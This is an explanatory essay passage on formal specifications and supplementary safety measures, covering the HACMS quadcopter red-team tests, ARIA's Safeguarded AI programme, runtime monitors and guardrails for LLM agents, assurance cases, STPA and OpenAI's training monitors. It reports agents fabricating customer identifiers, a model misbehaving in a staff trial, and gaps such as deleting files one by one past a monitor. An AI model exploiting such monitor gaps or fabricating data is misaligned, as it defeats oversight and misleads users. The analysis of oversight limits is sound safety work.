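DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is the best-known test of narrow specifications under attack. Its researchers wanted to remove the kinds of bugs that let hackers take over vehicles. They assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle's design and source code but have no physical access to the vehicle, and that its hardware worked correctly.

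The programme began by giving professional hackers, called the Red Team, six weeks to break into the vehicles. They demonstrated serious vulnerabilities in every one. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly it themselves.

The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. They proved that:

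- the software is memory-safe, which defeats the many attacks that make a program read or write memory it shouldn't;
- the quadcopter drops every message that is malformed or lacks authentication;
- the motor controller eventually acts on every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter.

Without the last property, a quadcopter that ignored all messages would have passed.

At seL4's rate, a full proof of correctness for 80,000 lines would have taken more than 200 person-years. The researchers instead proved much less about each line. They also rewrote many parts of the software, including the flight control, in a new language designed to produce memory-safe code, so programmers did not have to establish memory safety separately for each function.

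About 16 months into the programme, the Red Team got another six weeks, again with full access to the source code and design documents. This time they could not hack into the quadcopter. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as seL4 also held up under sustained attack on other real systems, including a manned helicopter.

This is good evidence that narrow specifications can improve security, because the attackers were skilled, had the source code and had succeeded before. It is weaker evidence about how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers also gave it a different processor and a new operating system. A rebuild by good engineers without any proofs might have stopped some of the same attacks. Fisher and colleagues do not report testing such a rebuild.

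The three properties also leave some risks uncovered. They cover only messages that arrive, so someone can still jam the radio. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and a command to climb may be useless if it takes effect ten seconds late. Someone who steals the operator's credentials can send authenticated messages, and the proof then ensures that the motor controller acts on them. The proof does not cover whether the quadcopter's flight plan takes it through a crowd. The researchers chose these limits, and a buyer who knows them can protect the credentials and check the flight plan by other means.

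### Landing on Mars

Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, is another case of specifying a component. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to look for flaws in the software's logic. The check did not cover the physical landing or the computer that ran the software, which could still have failed because of a short circuit or a defective transistor.

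Perseverance landed safely. We can't tell from one landing how much the check contributed, but we can roughly estimate the most it could contribute. About half of all Mars missions have failed. If software's share of the risk is the 20% that Dickson cites, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. This estimate assumes that the missions lost to software would otherwise have succeeded, and it includes early missions, which used very different computers. The reduction would be well worth having on a mission that takes years to prepare, but reducing the other risks required parachute tests, spare parts and a good landing site.

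### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into Safeguarded AI, a programme that began with a much broader goal. Its first director was David Dalrymple, lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out to challenge the claim that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.

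His plan centred on a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write the world model and safety specification for, say, an electricity grid. Other AI systems would train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that the controller met the specification. The controller could run only if a small, verified program accepted the proof.

Dalrymple gave an example of what such a specification might look like. In simplified notation, it is

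$$P\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v)\ \land\ \lnot\,\text{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v)\big) < 10^{-4}$$

Here v is a person, and the subscripts refer to the model's outcomes when the AI controller acts and when it does nothing. The formula requires the AI to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

This is a much more ambitious property than memory safety, and the difficulty is mostly in defining "harmed" and "nothing". Suppose the whole city would lose power and everybody would be harmed if the grid's controller did nothing. Then nobody counts as unharmed in the comparison, and a controller that cut off half the city for no reason would satisfy the formula. An engineer could compare the AI with the grid's existing controller instead, but would have to notice the problem first.

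Even this plan involved a lot of narrowing. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain and listed criteria for choosing it. The domain had to be "known in principle", so that scientists already understood it and could measure it, and "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences at the start did not greatly change the result. The main difficulty should be the number of parts in the system. An electricity grid fits these criteria well. Some of the other candidates he listed, such as long-term research planning and robots in human environments, fit them less well because people are hard to predict.

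ARIA announced a change of direction in November 2025, and Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, published a new version of the thesis in May 2026. ARIA dropped or changed several parts of the plan:

- It cancelled the £18m machine-learning project that was to adapt AI models for the gatekeeper, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof.
- It decided not to go ahead with a second round of funding for applications such as energy networks and clinical trials, although existing projects could finish.
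- It stopped counting on early international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

Ammann gives two reasons. AI had progressed faster than the programme expected, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains how the faster progress affected the £18m project. He expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that events had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer way to deploy powerful AI reduces risk less if anyone can get the same capabilities without using it.

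ARIA says its conviction in the original vision is unchanged, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the change means that the larger claim has been tested less than Dalrymple planned. In one earlier project, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA does not report that anyone has used those models to deploy a controller with a proven limit on harm.

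Ammann also says that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness in models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. In 1985, Smith wanted to describe all program verification as checking consistency.

### Starting with cybersecurity

ARIA's first focus is now cybersecurity, where it hopes AI can make proofs easy enough to produce that they can protect widely used software. It cites HACMS as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS and is the first author of the paper about it, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA also cites a benchmark that gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and required them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Rust with the Verus verifier,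 and 27% in Lean. They did not have to write the specifications themselves.

Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People who rely on a proof would no longer need to trust whoever or whatever found it, but they would depend even more on S and D. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

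In one project that ARIA suggests in its call, a team could verify the software that decides which devices may connect to each other over WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between computers. The team would prove that only authorised devices can reach what the policy permits. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that identities are issued correctly, and reviewers would have to examine those assumptions. If a clerk issued an identity to an impostor, the verified software would let the impostor in. Easterbrook's password-protected door has the same weakness.

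ARIA acknowledges in the call that a specification may be incomplete, that a description of the attackers may omit real attacks, and that assumptions may fail in use. It therefore has an independent team attack every component. Builders spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the independent team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend another week reviewing the result and choosing the next target. The HACMS Red Team had six weeks to attack, but ARIA's attackers can watch the builders' work throughout and will use AI. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for missing assumptions too.

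The agency has since chosen eight projects and given them £22m. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme's page describes these aims but gives no results, so it is too early to say whether AI has made proofs practical on this scale.

### Risks outside the boundary

ARIA claims only that defenders can win against what it calls "pure cyber" attacks, meaning those that consist of sending bits through wires. If engineers can specify how a system may behave and prove that it never does anything else, attackers have no unintended behaviour left to find. The definition excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, compromising suppliers, and reading secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA acknowledges that these attacks matter and need other defences.

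ARIA estimates that attacks inside the boundary account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Preventing them would be a major achievement, but it would probably save less than that share, because an attacker who can no longer break the software may telephone an employee and ask for a password instead. ARIA replies that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes, which would make attacks more expensive overall. This seems right, but only if organisations spend the effort they save on those routes, and an organisation that has just bought "provably secure" software may be tempted to spend less.

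People also tend to find new uses for a system that works. Suppose a delivery company hears that hackers could not break into the HACMS quadcopter and buys a fleet to carry parcels. The quadcopters land in strangers' gardens, where anyone can pick one up and open it. The researchers had excluded attackers with physical access, so their test results do not apply. The company may not know this, since it has not changed the software.

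Cars have already gone through something like this. Manufacturers put brakes, steering and door locks under software control for good reasons, such as preventing skids. They also added ways to reach that software from outside the car. Since 1996, American law has required a diagnostic port under the steering wheel. Manufacturers later added hands-free phone links and a mobile connection that lets them call for help after a crash or unlock the doors for an owner who has lost the keys.

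Fisher and colleagues describe how researchers then broke into cars. In 2010, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that someone who plugged into the port of the car they studied could replace the software on every computer in it, because all its internal networks were connected. A year later they did the same without touching the car, in four ways. One used a doctored song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player. In 2015, other researchers hacked a Jeep through its mobile connection and disabled the transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway. The demonstration led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

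As far as Fisher and colleagues report, none of these cars had a formally verified brake controller. If one had, its proof might well have assumed that only the car's own computers could send the controller messages. That is reasonable for a car with no outside connections, but anyone who later adds a telephone link or a better CD player has to know that the brakes depend on this assumption.

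## Strategies that supplement specification

The car's manufacturer could also make the brake controller check its assumption. Each of the car's computers would sign its messages, and the controller would ignore any message without a valid signature. This would stop a command sent over a telephone link that somebody added later, but not one from a CD player that held a valid key and was under an attacker's control.

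Engineers, lawyers and AI researchers have developed several supplements like this one for specifications that are incomplete or rest on doubtful assumptions. Which one helps depends on whether the problem is in D, S or R.

### Monitors with a simpler fallback

A runtime monitor checks whether a stated property or assumption still holds while the system operates. It is most useful when something safe can take over after a failed check. Lui Sha described the standard design, the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch. In each cycle, the switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if the simple one could still keep the system safe from any state it might be in at the next check. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had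 new flight control laws and kept laws based on the 747's as a backup.

Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart at up to 2 metres a second. The brakes slow the cart at 1 metre per second squared, and the switch measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second. The cart needs 2 metres to stop and can travel 0.2 metres before the next check, so the switch must apply the brakes once an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres away. A verifier can then prove, without a model of the learned controller, that the cart never hits a stationary obstacle. The switch enforces S even though the controller has not been proved to satisfy it. The proof still assumes a D in which the brakes work and the sensor can detect obstacles such as glass doors.

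Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to machine learning in "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" (2018). Engineers write a safety requirement in temporal logic and build a rough model of the surroundings. For every state of the model, software then works out which actions let the system keep meeting the requirement whatever the surroundings do next. A "shield" lets those actions through and replaces any other action with a safe one. The guarantee no longer holds if the real surroundings do something the model excludes.

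For LLM agents, Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. AgentSpec, one of the systems in their review, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and took only milliseconds to check each rule. However, Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. A monitor that blocks deleting a whole folder might still let an agent delete a thousand files one at a time.

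Blocking bad actions also doesn't make an agent good at its job. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 conversations as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents had to follow rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. In one setup, the model also acted as a verifier that checked each proposed action and sent back those that broke the rules. With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet the agent completed only 0.6% of its tasks without breaking a rule, and another 20.9% while breaking at least one.

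The study's figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement reduces safe completion. Depending on the model and setting, the agents safely completed 0.0% to 2.6% of tasks without a verifier and 0.0% to 4.7% with the verifier that knew the rules. The agents could hardly do the tasks within the rules even without a verifier, and adding one changed that little while making them use 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

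The 94.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with the many completed tasks in which the agent broke a rule. It probably leaves out many cases of the most common violation, in which the agent made up an identifier. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, an agent working without a verifier looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend an ordinary program that rejects any identifier the agent did not get from an earlier step. Engineers could specify this narrow property formally.

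The study was also a poor test of the Simplex idea. The same model proposed the actions and judged them, and after three rejections in a row the system carried out the last proposal anyway, so there was no fallback. (This happened in under 1.5% of the conversations with a verifier, and ending those conversations instead would have changed the results very little.)

*OSGuard* (2026) reports an equally small effect with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a computer while Gemini 3 Pro Preview served as a guardrail, checking its actions. Adding the guardrail left the share of tasks completed safely at 62.2% and reduced the share completed unsafely from 37.8% to 33.3%. These percentages fit 45 runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one that would have succeeded.

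Dantas and colleagues describe a more encouraging system, Agent-C, which generates a compliant action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Sah's result is not directly comparable because it involved different models, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit comes from replacing a rejected action with a compliant one.

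Sometimes it is better to stop a system than to let it continue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI monitors its most capable models during training. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of one, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required for the activity it covers. Pausing is a good fallback here because a paused training run harms nobody, but staff may take up to an hour to do it.

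### Treating the written goal as evidence

A monitor enforces a rule as written, so it misses whatever the rule omits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat a written goal as evidence of what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which she hadn't considered.

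The robot needs a model of how Alice came to write what she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would value in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote for the terrains, w* is the list she would really want, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ(ξ) counts each terrain along a route ξ, and the average is over the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃.

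The training environment has no lava, so the count for lava is always zero and its true weight drops out of the formula. Alice would have written the same reward whether she hated or loved lava. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward and keeps its initial uncertainty.

In a made-up example, a robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step. The short route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the long route takes eight steps on dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava step adding −5, 0 or +5 to the usual penalty.

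| True weight of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +5 | +6 | −8 |

A robot that takes Alice literally gives lava a weight of 0, since she gave it none, and walks through it. A robot that maximises the average also walks through the lava, because the short route averages −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route whose worst case is best. It therefore takes the long route around the lava, whose worst case is −8, compared with −14 for the short route.

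In their simulations, robots built this way entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally, even when the designer had given them no lava detector. The robots built this way did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had been trained only on the familiar terrains and might label lava as the target. The researchers chose the rewards themselves, so the simulations don't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes.

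This approach protects R, but the caution is indiscriminate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also walk round a giant pot of gold. They expect the approach to be more useful for deciding when to ask Alice a question. The robot's candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If no candidate can represent what is wrong with lava, the robot has no reason to avoid lava.

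There is also a new domain assumption: the designer's reward must lead to approximately the best behaviour in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates it. If Alice was careless, or nobody recorded where she tested the robot, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the robot more information by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treating all the rewards as evidence of one goal.

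### Assurance cases

An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument with evidence and stated assumptions. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular context. A team building an assurance case starts with a broad claim, splits it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each. A careful team also lists defeaters, facts that would undermine the argument if true, and assigns someone to watch for them.

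The HACMS quadcopter could have come with such a case:

- Claim: nobody can take over the quadcopter by attacking its software.
- Evidence: the proofs, and six weeks of failed attacks.
- Assumption: attackers never have physical access.
- Defeater: the quadcopter lands where strangers can reach it.

A delivery company that read this would know that the question has to be reconsidered if it lands in people's gardens. The case mainly protects D by stating each assumption so that someone can challenge it.

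OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which an advanced model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

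*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of OpenAI's training safety guidelines. They require a safety case that covers the model's alignment training, containment and monitoring. A different person then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team must answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the model inside or outside the company.

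OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases by November. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also gave up the assumption that it could rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors them in most settings as well. A defeater should lead a developer to revise its assumptions in this way, but OpenAI learned of this one from an attack on another company.

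Outsiders can look for defeaters too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine claims such as "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but says their access is less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised.

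These are descriptions of a procedure, and it is too early to say whether the procedure prevents accidents. A bad safety case clearly can fail to prevent them. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. A dissenting report is a sensible remedy for that attitude, provided its author can annoy colleagues without suffering for it.

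### Analysing the whole organisation

Writing an assurance case still requires a way to find its assumptions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the premise that many accidents happen without any component breaking, because the people and machines in charge did not keep the system within safe limits. The analysis therefore covers managers and regulators as well as software.

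The stalled taxis in San Francisco are a good short example, although the illustration that follows is not Waymo's own analysis.

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here a patient might die because a stopped taxi blocks an ambulance.
2. They draw the control structure. Cars ask remote workers for confirmation, workers answer, managers decide how many workers are on duty and when cars must ask, and a regulator sets conditions for the service.
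3. They take each control action and ask how it could cause the hazard. It might be missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. A worker's confirmation, for instance, could arrive too late.
4. They look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The confirmation might be late because the network is down, because a worker is distracted, or because more cars are asking than there are workers.

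The last scenario leads to two new requirements that could go into S. A car that gets no answer within 30 seconds should leave the junction if it can do so safely, and managers should get a warning when the queue grows. The analysis also exposed the assumption in D that failed in the power cut.

Before the power cut, a team could have asked "why might this answer be late?", which is a much narrower question than "what could go wrong in San Francisco?", though the right scenario is easy to find after the event. Leveson and John Thomas report in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in comparisons STPA found the scenarios that older methods found and many more. They also report that in some comparisons only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. Nobody can count the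 scenarios that every method missed.

A wider analysis can include pressures that never appear in a software specification. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He says that its sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. In STPA, a launch date is a control action, so analysts can ask what happens when it comes too early, although managers may still not move it.

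### Institutions that fill the gaps

No analysis will find every gap, but people have long experience of working with incomplete agreements. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), by computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, draws on that experience. Economists have found that almost every contract is incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything, can't afford to write it all down, or couldn't prove some breaches in court. Contracts work anyway because laws, courts and shared customs supply the missing terms.

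Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. The contract doesn't mention the vase in the way, but the worker walks round it because he knows that if he broke it, his employer would be angry, he might have to pay for it, and other people would think him a fool. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the robot's reward to a contract without the legal and social institutions that normally surround it, and argue that AI researchers need to build ways for machines to fill gaps as a community would.

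Institutions fill gaps in their rules in a fairly regular sequence. Somebody appeals a decision or reports an incident, and a person with authority considers the rule's purpose and settles the case. Others can then rely on that decision, and when similar cases accumulate, the people in charge revise the rule. This protects R, including against open texture, because nobody has to imagine the strange case in advance. For example, a park authority can decide about Fuller's truck when the patriots ask. Baseball's challenge format is also an appeal of this kind, but a machine decides it.

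Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential incident reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The regulator waives some penalties so that it can learn about near misses.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company revised its safeguards after a model built for long tasks failed during a staff trial in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI assessed the results itself, and replaying old failures can't show how the safeguards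 would handle a new one.

The analogy with contracts is weakest on incentives, because a robot has no job or wages to lose as a worker does. A court can make the robot's owner pay for the vase, which gives the owner a reason to improve the robot, but the owner may not be able to work out how.

The five strategies can't easily replace one another, because they protect different terms and need different things from outside.

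| Strategy | Protects | Evidence so far | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor with fallback | S, and D when it checks assumptions | Long use in aircraft, mixed results for LLM agents | A safe state that the system can reach in time |
| Written goal as evidence | R | Small simulations | A good model of the designer |
| Assurance case | Mainly D | Long use in industry, including a notorious failure | Honest critics with access |
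| STPA | D, and S through new constraints | Comparisons by its developers | Managers who act on the findings |
| Appeal, reporting and revision | R | Courts and aviation | Time to correct the mistake |

### Specifying the fallback

A fallback needs a specification too. Suppose an airline adds a monitor that compares the wheel pulses with the aircraft's speed from satellite navigation. The pulses stop while the aircraft is moving at 120 knots, so D₂ appears to be false. If the aircraft is on a flooded runway, the computer should unlock reverse thrust. But an aircraft flying just above the runway gives the same readings, and unlocking reverse thrust there could be disastrous. Engineers still have to specify what the computer should do when the monitor detects a problem.

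Stopping isn't always safe either, as the stalled taxis showed. An AI agent that pauses halfway through a transfer may have taken money out of one account without paying it into the other.

Defenders of this strategy can reply that a fallback is usually much easier to specify than the whole task. The warehouse cart's engineers can define a safe stop without defining efficient delivery. This reply is strong for carts, lifts and training runs, but weaker for an aircraft in flight, which can't stop. That is why the Boeing 777 needed a second set of control laws.

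### People who are supposed to take over

Systems often rely on a person as the fallback. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this can go wrong. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over in unusual and difficult situations, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. The rest of the time, the operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly after about half an hour.

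A more recent study found what looks like the same loss of skill among doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study of 19 doctors and 1,443 patients was observational, so other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall.

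People may also trust the machine too much to watch it. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. American investigators partly blamed Uber for doing too little about its operators' complacency.

Monitors can make this worse. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session and prompt the user to choose whether to continue. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one session in 1,000 contains a real violation, and that the monitor flags 99% of those sessions and 2% of the rest. In 100,000 sessions, it flags 99 with a real violation and 1,998 without one. A user who has clicked "continue" after twenty false alarms will probably click it again when the alarm is real.

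Better training can help. Bainbridge suggested regular practice, by hand or on a simulator, and airlines already put their pilots through simulated emergencies. A company could plant test violations among the real alerts and measure how many its reviewers catch. Both remedies cost more as the machine improves, because people then get less practice from real failures. Managers may also struggle to justify paying for practice at handling failures that never seem to happen.

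### Harm that nobody can reverse

Appeals and revisions cannot help people whom a failure has already killed. Smith's objection to learning missile defence through use applies to any institution that waits for a failure before making corrections. It also applies to slower harm, since many decisions that are each reversible can together leave a company unable to run without its AI system.

Institutions can supplement a specification by acting before serious harm occurs. A reviewer can veto a training run, a regulator can allow ten taxis before a thousand, and people can learn from a reported near miss before anyone dies. Designers can also require approval for actions that people couldn't undo. An agent might edit files freely but need a second signature to destroy the last backup. Someone still has to decide what counts as irreversible, which is a narrower question than what counts as harm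 but can still be hard to answer. For example, a program might classify publishing a secret or a dangerous recipe as reversible because it can delete the page afterwards.

### The missing number

Dalrymple wanted a proof that the chance of harm stays below one in 10,000. None of these strategies gives such a bound. The warehouse cart proof covers collisions with stationary obstacles and assumes the brakes work. STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, and an assurance case may end in a judgement that the risk is acceptable.

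Without a numerical measure of safety, a regulator can't easily tell whether two monitors and a yearly review are safer than one monitor and a monthly review, or when a company has done enough. Adding layers of protection doesn't settle this, because their benefit depends on how often they fail together. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, one attack in 1,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when all three miss the same attacks. OpenAI uses several layers so that it depends less on any one of them, but how often they fail together is hard to measure before an attack.

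The reply is that such a number is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, the chance that the world model is wrong. This objection makes the number less useful but doesn't supply an alternative. Engineers can measure the brakes of a lift or a cart thousands of times, so in those cases advocates of formal guarantees are right to ask for a number, and engineers should provide it.

### Using both

Most of these strategies work better with some formal specification. The switch in a Simplex design is a good target for verification because it is small and the system's safety depends on it. A proof is strong evidence in an assurance case, and its assumptions provide a list of possible defeaters. Engineers can automatically turn an assumption written in temporal logic into a monitor if the system has sensors for what the assumption mentions. Incident investigators need records that nobody has altered,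 and "no program changes a log entry after writing it" is about as easy to specify as memory safety.

These strategies in turn improve the specification. A monitor shows when D has become false, STPA suggests constraints missing from S, and an appeal shows where R doesn't match what people want. ARIA's programme already works partly this way, with attackers looking for missing assumptions between rounds of proof.

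The brake controller could use all of these strategies. Its makers prove that it obeys only signed messages, and the assurance case lists the assumption that only the car's own computers hold keys. A monitor counts rejected messages and reports a sudden rise. An STPA analysis shows that the CD player team can give the CD player a key without telling the brake team, so the company requires both teams to approve every new key. When a garage reports a car that braked for no reason, investigators have a log they can trust. But if an attacker takes over a CD player that has an approved key, its messages carry genuine signatures, so the controller accepts them and the count of rejected messages stays at zero. The attack succeeds unless someone questioned, before approving the key, whether the CD player needed to send messages to the brakes.
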